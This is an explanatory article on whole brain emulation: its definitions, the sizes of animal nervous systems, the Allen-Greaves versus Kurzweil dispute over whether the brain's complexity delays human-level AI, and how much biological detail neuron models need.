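# Brain Emulation, the Complexity of the Brain, and the Timing of Human-Level AI

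## What is brain emulation, and how does it bear on human-level AI?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal processes of a nervous system closely enough that those processes make it behave as the original does. Researchers call a model of an entire brain a whole brain emulation, and popular writing often calls the human case "uploading". Nobody has produced a faithful emulation of any animal. The idea matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence because a good enough emulation of a human brain would be a human-level AI, meaning one that can do nearly all the cognitive work a person can. Many writers call that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though their definitions differ.

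Much of the vocabulary of brain emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute based on a May 2007 workshop for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to identify the technologies that an emulation would need, list the open questions, and suggest experiments to help answer them. They wrote that emulation mattered because it could provide a test bed for neuroscience, affect the economy by making brains copyable, allow backup copies of people, and test old ideas in the philosophy of mind. They saw emulation as a well-defined goal that might be reached by extending existing technology, whereas there was no clear measure of how far AI still had to go. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) revisits the subject for a worm, the larval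 zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The brain's main signalling cells are neurons. A typical neuron has branches that collect signals and one long fibre that carries its own signal away. Signals arriving at the branches raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels down the fibre to the synapses, the contacts with other neurons. At most synapses, it triggers the release of a chemical that makes the receiving cell a little more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one).

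Unlike the connections in a fixed circuit, synapses strengthen and weaken with activity, and new ones form while old ones disappear. Learning depends on these changes, which are called plasticity. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong written with the help of an AI model, distinguishes changes in synaptic strength that last from a fraction of a second to seconds, changes that build up over minutes to hours, and rewiring over days to weeks. Biologists understand the slower processes less well.

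In neuromodulation, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin change how neurons and synapses respond, often across many cells at once. Common antidepressants act on serotonin and alter how a person processes emotion. So a wiring diagram only partly describes a brain. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes the state of the network in terms of ion concentrations, receptor density and the chemical tags on proteins, among other things. How much of this a model must include is an open question.

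The table gives the sizes of the nervous systems that matter most here. All but two of the figures come from the website of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The worm's exact neuron count comes from *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), an introduction for lay readers by the physician who led the report project, and the human synapse count comes from the LessWrong memo.

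| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 6,200 | 0.002 mm³ |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | no settled figure | 0.08 mm³ |
| Fruit fly (adult) | about 140,000 | about 50 million | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per mm³ | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 170 trillion | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

The number of neurons grows about 500-fold from worm to fly, another 500-fold from fly to mouse, and about 1,200-fold from mouse to human. The number of synapses grows even faster, so the average neuron has roughly 20 synapses in the worm, 360 in the fly and 2,000 in the human. The human figure may well be low. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons treats 600 synapses per neuron as five to ten times too few, which implies 3,000 to 6,000.

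### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run an old machine's software by reproducing what the old processor and memory did, without modelling their electronics. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the idea to brains. In their usage, a simulation only has to produce the same results as the original, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causal steps, described at whatever level of detail suits the purpose.

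They also defined simulation and emulation strictly. Suppose a system with state x(t) and inputs I follows a rule f, so that its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f once their states are paired. This added condition excludes a model that works quite differently inside and relies on a specially chosen G to produce the right outputs.

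Brains probably cannot meet this standard exactly. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference between two starting states grows until the resulting histories have little in common. Even a physically perfect copy of a brain could therefore fail. Sandberg and Bostrom get around this by pointing out that brains function despite considerable internal noise. If a model's errors are smaller than that noise, the model follows a path that the original might have followed, and an observer could not tell which was which.

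For a worm one can turn this into a bench test. In Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, the standard is that a poke or a flash of light should get the same response from the model as from the animal, and that the model should go on acting like a worm over time instead of piling up errors. (The magazine's word for such a model is "simulation", which is common usage and a steady source of confusion.)

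Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction and tie it to "a chosen level of biophysical detail". The level matters because a model could reproduce the causes of behaviour at the level of spikes while leaving out the molecular events that produce the spikes. They give the example of a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. On subjects that the diary does cover, the language model and an emulation might be hard to tell apart, so a test of an emulation has to include situations outside the data used to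 build it.

Schons has wavered on whether language models in general are brain simulators. In comments for Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), he said they were "in a sense", but in his essay of the same year he denied it because their architecture differs from the brain's. Under the 2025 definition, a simulation need not share the inner workings of its target, so a difference in architecture doesn't disqualify them. A better objection is that a general language model has no particular brain as its target.

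### How much of a brain counts

Under these definitions, almost any detailed model could be called an emulation of something, so Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for what they call a minimal brain emulation. The model must include approximately all the neurons, represent different types of cell, and run at the time scale of spiking. An accurate connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, must constrain its wiring. Each neuron must be at least a point neuron, a unit without spatial structure that sums its inputs and spikes at a threshold.

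A model that meets this minimum standard may still be a bad one. The authors treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured by comparing the model's predictions with the living animal. The standard also doesn't require plasticity or neuromodulation. This is harmless for a study of how a fly grooms itself, but it matters a great deal for human-level AI, because a person who could never learn anything new could do very little of a person's work. The LessWrong memo describes such models as having frozen weights, and estimates that their behaviour might stay plausible for only seconds or minutes. Schons's lay guide sets a stricter standard, which it calls "biologically faithful" emulation. This requires full growth and pruning of connections, interacting modulatory systems, neuron models with several electrical compartments, and a virtual body.

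"Whole brain" also has to be defined numerically, since authors have used the phrase loosely. In the report, Zanichelli and colleagues require a model to include at least 90 percent of the neurons in the target brain. Their website sets a stricter rule of 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. Under the 90 percent rule, a human model could leave out 8.6 billion neurons, more than a hundred mouse brains contain, and they could be missing from any part of the brain. The volume condition at least prevents a model from omitting a large region that contains few neurons.

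### Recording, mapping and modelling

Emulating a brain requires recording its activity, mapping its wiring, and building a working model from both. Ideally, all the data come from one animal.

Researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. They insert electrodes, or engineer the neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch how the others respond. This lets them identify causal effects, whereas passive recording yields only correlations.

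Mapping comes afterwards, because it destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section. People then correct the software's mistakes, a slow process called proofreading. Standard images show the neurons' shapes and where they touch, but very little chemistry, so they don't show which receptors a given synapse has and show little about how strong it is.

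The modeller then writes an equation for every neuron and connects the equations according to the wiring map. Each equation contains adjustable numbers, such as how quickly the neuron recovers after a spike and how strongly each synapse acts. The map supplies few of these values, so the modeller adjusts the others until the model's activity matches some of the recordings, then checks the model against the rest. The modeller can also connect the model to a virtual body and compare its movements with the animal's. If they differ, something is missing from the data or the equations, and the mismatch helps show which measurement to make next. Schons thinks the main difficulty is getting the data to set these numbers, ahead of storage or computing speed.

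Sandberg and Bostrom had divided the work differently, into scanning, interpreting the scan, and simulating. Software would estimate the model's parameters from the scan itself, and recording from the living brain was not one of the main capabilities. Recording has since become one, which fits a point Zanichelli and colleagues stress, that nobody can yet reliably infer what a neuron does from what it looks like. They expect that recording every cell in a mammalian brain will remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They plan instead to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply that relation to larger brains for which they will have little more than a structural map. No one has tested whether a relation learned in a fish or a fly will hold in a human.

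### A generic brain or a particular one

The diary example concerned one person's memories, which are a more demanding target than a human brain in general. Sandberg and Bostrom ranked the possible achievements by level. The lowest levels are a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two, none of which is an emulation. The next is a model that shows basic brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of sleep. After that comes the species-generic emulation, which has the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of a human, and then the individual emulation, which resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. The highest levels concern filling a social role, having conscious experience, and being the same person as the original, but they set these aside as poorly understood.

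A generic emulation would be enough for human-level AI, provided it could learn a job. The "social role" rung, which includes doing all the tasks of some normally human job, is close to what AI forecasters have in mind. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic anyway, because modellers will have to pool data from many individuals to get enough coverage. But a person's knowledge lies largely in the detail of their own synapses, so a composite of many people's wiring might contain no one's knowledge in usable form. A generic emulation might therefore need something like an upbringing before it could do any work.

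### Three routes to human-level AI

Learning from the brain, copying it and building AI products are different routes to human-level AI. The brain's complexity is a much bigger obstacle to some of these routes than to others.

One route is to understand the principles by which the brain perceives, remembers and reasons, and then build them into a machine. Schons describes emulations as a way to study evolution's solutions to computational problems so that people can use them elsewhere. Complexity obstructs this route most directly, since the principles may be numerous, entangled and hard to recognise.

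Another route is to copy the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this requires a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but little understanding of the whole. If synchronised oscillations turn out to bind the parts of a thought together, for example, a correct model of the neurons would produce those oscillations even if its builders had never heard of them. They conceded that some understanding is unavoidable, because without it nobody would know which data to collect or how to test the result. Their argument also rests on assumptions that could prove false: that a computer can compute whatever the brain does that affects behaviour, that finer events stop mattering below some level of detail, and that a practical machine can run the model. On this route, the brain's complexity mainly means more to measure and compute,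 along with uncertainty about which details matter.

The remaining route is to engineer AI without copying the brain. Schons compares this to flight, where engineers built aeroplanes with metal frames and jet engines without having to reproduce feathers and muscles. Language models take this route. They start from random numbers, which training adjusts to improve their predictions without using brain data. In his lay guide, Schons writes that they already surpass people in many cognitive tasks, while sharing very little with brain tissue beyond the term "neural network".

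Human-level AI arrives as soon as one of the three routes, understanding, copying or engineering, succeeds. For example, if understanding would succeed in 2100, copying in 2070 and engineering in 2040, human-level AI would arrive in 2040. If the brain proved far more complicated than anyone supposed, and this delayed understanding and copying by a century, the date would still be 2040. The complexity of the brain delays human-level AI only if engineering fails, or is so slow that one of the other routes would have succeeded first. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

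The calculation assumes that E does not depend on the brain, which one can dispute in two ways. Engineers may need an idea that only neuroscience can supply, in which case the difficulty of understanding the brain would delay them too. Or the brain's complexity may be a sign that general intelligence requires a great deal of machinery however it is built, so artificial systems will have to become comparably complex before they match a person. Anyone who argues that human-level AI will arrive late because the brain is complex, as Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen did against the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2011, needs a claim like these as well as the facts about neurons.

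## Why did some argue that the brain's complexity would delay human-level AI?

Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made the best-known version of this argument in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an October 2011 essay for *Technology Review*. The title contradicts that of Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. By "singularity" they meant the point at which ever smarter machines surpass all human capabilities, so that nobody can predict what happens next. Kurzweil expected it around 2045, but he expected machines to match people earlier. In a 2013 Fortune interview, *Can we reverse engineer the brain*, he predicted a functioning artificial brain by 2029 and said he had consistently given that date.

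Allen and Greaves allowed that a singularity might happen one day, but they thought it would be "a very long time coming", according to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of arguments. They wrote that Kurzweil's timeline would require a massive acceleration in the science of every facet of the brain, and they saw no sign of one.

### The argument step by step

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) is a restatement of the essay as numbered premises, by a group that studies AI forecasts. In condensed form, the argument runs:

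1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as faster hardware.
2. The software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a copy of a brain, or from an equivalent that engineers build from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain in enough detail by 2045.
4. Nobody is likely to copy a brain by 2045, because a good scan still leaves open how the parts behave.
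5. AI researchers are unlikely to build an equivalent from scratch by 2045, because they appear to be far from it and their progress doesn't appear to be exponential.
6. So human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

Allen and Greaves were less open to alternatives than Premise 2 suggests. In extracts quoted in Al Fin's *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they wrote that the software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". They thought the other two routes also depended on this understanding. Copying a brain would require knowing how its parts work, and AI researchers would run into the same mounting complexity as neuroscientists.

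The conclusion depends on that link between the routes. If each of the three routes independently had an 80 percent chance of failing by 2045, the probability that all three would fail would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, which is too low for a confident forecast. Allen and Greaves needed a common cause that would make the routes fail together, and they proposed the brain's complexity. They were also arguing about the singularity, which Kurzweil's schedule places 16 years after human-level AI, so they could be right about 2045 even if machines matched people well before then.

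### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves saw a pattern in research on natural systems that they called the "complexity brake". The deeper scientists go, the more specialised knowledge they need, and the more complicated their theories become. In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes the passage where they apply this to the brain. A computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, so an engineer who understands one understands most of them. In the brain, they wrote, evolution and the environment have refined every structure and circuit individually, so a closer look reveals more variation to explain. Kling thought the same was true of cancer and macroeconomics.

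They also thought that discoveries in brain science come at irregular intervals. AI Impacts lists their examples: long-term potentiation (a lasting strengthening of synapses after intense activity), the arrangement of the cortex in columns, and plasticity. Each changed researchers' understanding of what they were studying, and no one could have predicted its timing by extrapolating from past progress.

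A simple model shows that the brake is compatible with exponential growth in research tools. Let U be the number of steps of understanding that scientists have completed. Suppose research capacity grows as e^(gt), where t is time in years, while the effort needed for the next step grows as e^(kU). Then dU/dt = e^(gt) / e^(kU), and after a while U rises at a steady g/k steps per year. If capacity doubles every two years and each step takes twice as much effort as the last, scientists complete one step every two years indefinitely. Exponential growth in computing power would then produce only linear progress in understanding. Predicting a date from this model requires g, k and the number of steps remaining, but neither side gave values for k or the number of steps.

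Allen and Greaves didn't think the complexity brake would last forever. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their concession that the brain is a finite set of neurons obeying physical principles, so its complexity must eventually run out. They also said the pace of progress would depend on the arrival of powerful new theories, and a good theory can make a subject simpler. One reader of Kling's post gave Newton as an example, but another replied that Newton had uncovered complexity nobody knew was there. The history of physics supports both readers, so the brake is hard to use for forecasting.

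### Bird anatomy and the copying of brains

Allen and Greaves used an analogy, quoted by Ayesha and Parag Khanna in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, to show why a scan would not be enough. To simulate a bird's flight in various conditions, programmers need to know how the parts of its body function together, as well as having a complete diagram of its anatomy. Likewise, a perfect wiring diagram of a brain would not show how its neurons respond to their inputs.

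The writer Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied within days that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise argued that copying a brain requires knowing the local rules of its parts but little understanding of the whole. A programmer with the right equations for muscle, feather and air could simulate a bird in flight without a theory of lift. The bird analogy therefore shows that anatomy alone is insufficient, but not that copying requires understanding the foundations of cognition. Allen and Greaves needed that second claim to argue that difficulty in understanding the brain would also delay copying it. Copying might still be late if the local rules are very hard to measure.

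Birds are also an awkward example, given the history of aeroplanes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses this history against appeals to the brain's complexity. It matches a list of brain features that artificial networks lack, such as the growth of new neurons, with a list of ways birds differ from flying machines, which have propellers and fixed wings. Machines flew despite these many differences. A critic therefore has to say which missing brain feature matters and why, although the comparison doesn't prove that intelligence is possible without those features.

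Some readers made a similar objection at the time. One complained in a 2011 forum thread, *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, that Allen focused too much on replicating human intelligence as a prerequisite. Premise 5, the essay's answer to this, was the least developed part of the argument. It also looks weaker now, given the progress of language models.

### Kurzweil's reply

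Kurzweil (2011) began *Kurzweil responds*, published on 19 October, by complaining that Allen did not appear to have read the book whose title he was parodying. Allen and Greaves had cited only a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. In it, Kurzweil claimed that technology has advanced at least exponentially since its beginning, because each generation of methods helps to produce the next. He applied this to brain scanning as well as computing, so he expected both the data and the means of processing them to multiply.

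Allen and Greaves had objected that such "laws" aren't physical laws and can stop holding. Kurzweil replied that nobody can predict the path of a single molecule in a gas, yet the gas as a whole follows the laws of thermodynamics very precisely. Similarly, he said, individual projects are unpredictable, but price-performance and capacity follow smooth curves. He also argued that progress in one technology can stop while the wider trend continues. Vacuum tubes, for example, stopped shrinking in the 1950s, and research pressure then produced their successor.

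The comparison with a gas is weaker than it looks, because a gas is predictable only through the statistics of an enormous number of molecules, whereas technology depends on far fewer projects, many of which draw on the same funds and ideas. Still, the record of computing gave Kurzweil some grounds for confidence, and exponential growth makes his dates less sensitive to errors in the target. If a quantity doubles every year, an error of a factor of a thousand in the target changes the date by only about ten years.

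That protection works only for things that people can count. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, the biologist PZ Myers (2010) complained that Kurzweil gave no measure of how much people knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how quickly they were learning it. Kurzweil had said that people would understand the brain's basic principles of operation within two decades. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) argued that this target was so vague that Kurzweil could claim to have met it at any time. The critics were right about this, because charts of scanner resolution or processor speed don't measure how well people understand the brain.

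Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it, so he was not relying on Cannon's defence. He proposed that researchers work out how individual types of neurons behave, then how functional modules connect, and use what they learn to guide AI design. He added that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. If so, knowledge of the brain would speed up AI but would not be required for it, and premise 2 would not set an earliest date for human-level AI.

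### How much design fits in a genome?

Kurzweil's most original argument was against the claim that evolution had refined every circuit individually. He called this impossible, because the brain's design is in the genome and the genome is too small to hold that much detail. Myers attacked the argument twice in 2010 and quotes the calculation in full in the first attack, *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. The table follows Kurzweil's steps.

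| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs of DNA letters in the human genome | 3 billion |
| Two bits for each pair, since there are four possible letters | 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes (Kurzweil says about 800 million) |
| Remove repetition and compress | about 50 million bytes |
| Assign half to the brain | 25 million bytes |
| Convert to software, at 25 bytes per line | 1 million lines of code |

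Kurzweil's compressed figure varies. He gave 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, where he pointed out that Microsoft Word is larger, and 30 to 100 million in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. The variation makes little difference, because describing the wiring of an adult brain would take far more data. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a list of where each of his 100 trillion connections leads would fill about 460 trillion bytes. That is about 18 million times the 25 million bytes in the table, which provide only one bit of design for every 500,000 connections. Even if the genome didn't compress at all and all of it were devoted to the brain, there would be only one bit for about every 17,000 connections.

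Kurzweil concluded that the brain's design must repeat itself. He said that the cerebellum, which helps with skilled movement, repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times, and that the cortex has about a billion copies of a more complicated module for recognising patterns. A Fourmilab review of his later book describes the cortical module as roughly 100 neurons, wired according to the genome and then adjusted by learning. These numbers are rough, since a billion modules of 100 neurons would put 100 billion neurons in the cortex alone, more than the entire brain contains. But the arithmetic above, which shows the need for repetition, doesn't depend on the exact number of modules.

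### What the biologists objected to

Myers called the basic premise, that the brain's design is in the genome, "utterly false". In his account, the genome is a collection of molecular tools with some conditional logic attached. The brain takes shape as cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. Its sequence alone doesn't reveal what it does. Researchers had to find out by experiment that it interacts with other proteins in a pathway that regulates cell growth. By his reckoning, Kurzweil's method would reduce RHEB to about 12 bytes. (It would take 138 bytes uncompressed, and Kurzweil's savings come mainly from repeated sequences elsewhere in the genome, so 12 is unfair. But 138 bytes don't explain the protein either.)

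His second objection was an analogy with a computer chip. The number of transistors in an Intel processor doesn't show that the operating systems and games that run on it are simple, and a perfect emulator of the processor doesn't include the games. Similarly, he argued, the information in a seed doesn't limit how complex the process it starts can be.

One can test this with a standard measure from information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For the wiring of a newborn's brain,

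K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(cell machinery and chemistry) + K(surroundings) + K(chance events) + a constant.

Interactions between cells aren't a separate term because, however intricate they are, they follow from the things already on the list, just as a program of a few lines can print any number of digits of pi. So Myers was wrong if he meant that the interactions themselves create design information during development. The machinery term is probably small too, since the genome specifies the cell's proteins, unless parents pass on a lot of information outside their DNA.

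Chance may add enormously to the brain's complexity. Kurzweil himself said that the genome specifies processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves. But every newborn has a different set of accidents, and most of the resulting brains work, so someone designing a generic brain could use any typical set, while someone copying a particular person would need that person's own. Myers made this point about pyramidal neurons, the most common excitatory cells in the cortex, which share a general form although each is "as unique as a snowflake".

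Experience supplies the remaining information. The chip analogy fits best here, because the games on a computer come from outside the chip, just as a person's knowledge of French comes from outside the genome. Kurzweil granted that learning adds a significant amount of information, but replied that the same is true of AI systems. His bound therefore applies to a learning system before it has learned anything. The bound is still important because it means there is a compact recipe for a human-level learner, provided there are cells to carry it out and a world to learn from.

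The genome is compact, but calculating a brain from its DNA sequence would require simulating the chemistry of development, which Myers considered hopeless. He predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of its functions. Nobody could, although by that year DeepMind's AlphaFold program had become very good at predicting proteins' shapes, a problem Myers had listed as an unsolved first step. Kurzweil denied that he had proposed decoding the brain from the genome, saying he had meant only to refute the idea that a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code.

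A short program can also be hard to write. A design of 25 million bytes is one of 2^200,000,000 possible strings, and evolution needed hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to find one that works. Kurzweil suggested an ordinary software project when he compared the genome to a word processor, but a program's length is a poor guide to how long people will take to discover it.

The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, who had won a Nobel Prize for research on antibodies, objected to treating the brain as a computer. According to Scaruffi's *The Nature of Consciousness*, Edelman's theory of "neural Darwinism" began from the facts that the genome can't specify the brain's full structure and that individual brains differ greatly. Genes set general constraints on development, but not the exact position and shape of each cell. Edelman thought that experience then selects among the varied circuits,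 much as an infection selects among the body's varied antibodies. He told John Horgan that a satisfactory theory of the brain would need a satisfactory theory of neural anatomy (*My Testy Encounter with the Late, Great Gerald Edelman*, Scientific American).

Edelman's facts count against a modeller who builds a billion identical modules and expects a mind. They also count against Allen and Greaves, because if healthy brains differ so much in their fine wiring, general intelligence can't depend on getting every connection right. Edelman didn't think that biology ruled out an artificial mind. Kruglinski reports in *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?* that building a humanlike one was among Edelman's goals.

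### Which claims can evidence settle?

AI Impacts judged that Allen had given too little support for his claims about the speed of progress, and said that people with at least as much expertise disagreed with him. It said that settling the question would require comparable measures of achievement in brain science and in AI. Slow progress and a long way to go don't by themselves rule out human-level AI by a particular date.

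Researchers can measure several parts of the dispute, including how much detail a copy of a brain needs. If a model can leave out proteins such as RHEB and still predict what an animal does, then much of the complexity that impressed Myers is irrelevant to copying a brain. If the predictions fail without those proteins, the task is close to the one he described. Researchers can also track the growth of neural data by counting the neurons they have mapped or recorded and comparing the trend with the number in a human brain.

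It is harder to judge whether computing tools can keep pace. More data will not release the complexity brake if each new map takes more human labour to interpret than the last. The brake would loosen if software reduced the work of correcting maps, fitting models and finding regularities faster than new detail increased it. Judging this with the simple model above requires measuring k as well as g.

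The history of AI also offers a test of Allen and Greaves's claim that engineers need this knowledge. The claim would be supported if the main advances in AI had depended on discoveries about the brain. If engineers made progress without such discoveries, the argument would hold only as a forecast about neuroscience.

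## How much biological detail must a brain model include?

Nobody knows how much detail a brain model needs, and the amount probably differs between a model of a fly grooming itself and a model of a person doing a job. Modellers can represent a neuron by a single number, by the position of every atom, or by something in between. More detail requires more computing and more measurements, because a modeller who adds a variable has to find its value in every cell.

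### From firing rates to atoms

The simplest common choice is a firing-rate unit, which represents a neuron's activity as the number of spikes it fires per second. The unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the total into a rate. Most artificial neural networks use units like these. Because the units ignore the timing of individual spikes, they can't distinguish two spikes that arrive together from two that arrive 50 milliseconds apart.

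A point neuron does produce individual spikes, and it is the least detailed model that Zanichelli and colleagues accept in an emulation. The standard version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats the cell's membrane as a circuit that stores charge and slowly loses it. Between spikes, the voltage follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, t is time, V_rest is the voltage with no input, I is the incoming current, and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V.

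Suppose the resting voltage is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50, τ is 20 milliseconds, and a steady current makes R·I equal to 25 millivolts. If the voltage is now −60, the leak contributes −10 and the current contributes +25, so the voltage is rising at 15/20, or 0.75 millivolts per millisecond. One millisecond later it is about −59.25. It would level off at −45, but it crosses the threshold first and the neuron fires. If the voltage then resets to −70, the cycle takes 32 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 31 times per second. If the current were a quarter weaker, the voltage would level off at −51.25 and the neuron would never fire.

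Many real neurons fire in bursts, or fire quickly at first and then slow down, which this equation can't reproduce. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable for the cell's recovery and can imitate many such patterns with four adjustable parameters. But it is still a point neuron, and its parameters don't correspond to particular molecules in the cell.

A compartment model represents the neuron's shape. Neurons receive most of their input along branches called dendrites, where a distant synapse has a weaker and later effect on the cell body than a near one. The modeller divides the cell into pieces called compartments, each with its own voltage, and lets current flow between neighbouring compartments in proportion to the difference in voltage. Some models have thousands of compartments, though Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough in many situations.

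Ion-channel models explain where the spike comes from. Ion channels are protein pores that let charged atoms through the membrane, and many of them open or close as the voltage changes. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out the classic equation in 1952 from experiments on a giant nerve fibre of the squid:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Each g is the maximum conductance for sodium (Na), potassium (K) or a general leak (L), which is how easily current passes when all the channels of that type are open. Each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. The equation needs no artificial threshold or reset, because sodium rushing in produces the spike and potassium flowing out ends it. Modellers can also use it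 to predict what happens when a drug blocks one type of channel. They can apply it to a neuron modelled as a single point, or to every piece of a compartment model with many more types of channel.

A molecular model represents individual atoms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, such simulations usually cover less than a few millionths of a second, whereas ion channels often take thousandths of a second or longer to open. They consider it unrealistic to model even one neuron this way over a useful period. Atomic simulations are more likely to help by supplying numbers for simpler models.

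### How complicated is one neuron?

A unit that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold can't compute "one or the other, but not both", because if either of two excitatory inputs can trigger it alone, both together will too. Some dendrites can compute this function. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments in which calcium channels produced the largest electrical pulses when the input only just reached the threshold, and smaller ones when the input was stronger.

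In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried to measure how complex a whole neuron is by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. They took a compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from the rat cortex, with 12 ion channels in each dendritic compartment, and fed random spikes to its synapses. Then they trained networks to predict from the recent input whether the model would spike in each millisecond.

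They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. Guesswork scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For a simple integrate-and-fire neuron, a network with one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) scored 0.997. For the cortical neuron, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 units each, which scored 0.991 and accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage at the cell body. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

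These scores make the imitation look more accurate than it is, because spikes are rare. In the integrate-and-fire test, Beniaguev and colleagues allowed false alarms in 0.2 percent of the milliseconds without spikes. That is about two false spikes per second, for a neuron that fired only about twice per second. False spikes close to real ones may do little harm, but the imitation is not near-perfect.

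Most of the difficulty came from one type of molecule, the NMDA receptor. It responds to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory chemical, but at resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks its channel. The channel lets much more current through if nearby synapses have already raised the voltage. A synapse's effect therefore depends on activity at nearby synapses, so a single weight can't represent it. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors and left the other excitatory receptors in place, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did as well as the seven-layer network had before.

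They warned that their measure was an upper bound, since their training might have missed a smaller network. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same target to the same standard with a much smaller model, a unit that has several internal variables, each fading at its own speed. The seven-layer network had about 10 million adjustable parameters, whereas this unit needed about 53,000. A version that grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed about 8,000, or roughly six for each of the 1,278 inputs. Most of the apparent complexity had come from using an unsuitable type of network. The unit still needed around 20 internal variables, and its predictions became much worse when Spieler and colleagues simplified how it combined its inputs. A cortical neuron is more complicated than a point neuron, but by a much smaller factor than the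 first result suggested.

Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that neural networks of every depth imitated a model of a human neuron less accurately than a model of its rat counterpart, and attributes the difference to the human neuron's larger dendritic tree and stronger NMDA effects. A level of detail that is enough for a model of a rat brain may therefore not be enough for a model of a human brain.

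None of these experiments involved behaviour. The networks imitated a computer model of a neuron that received random input spread evenly over its dendrites. A living brain may use only a small part of what its neurons can do. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a note from the Hebrew University centre where Beniaguev worked, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 artificial ones but leaves open which of these abilities the brain uses. To find out, researchers would have to simplify the neurons in a working model of an animal and see whether its behaviour got worse.

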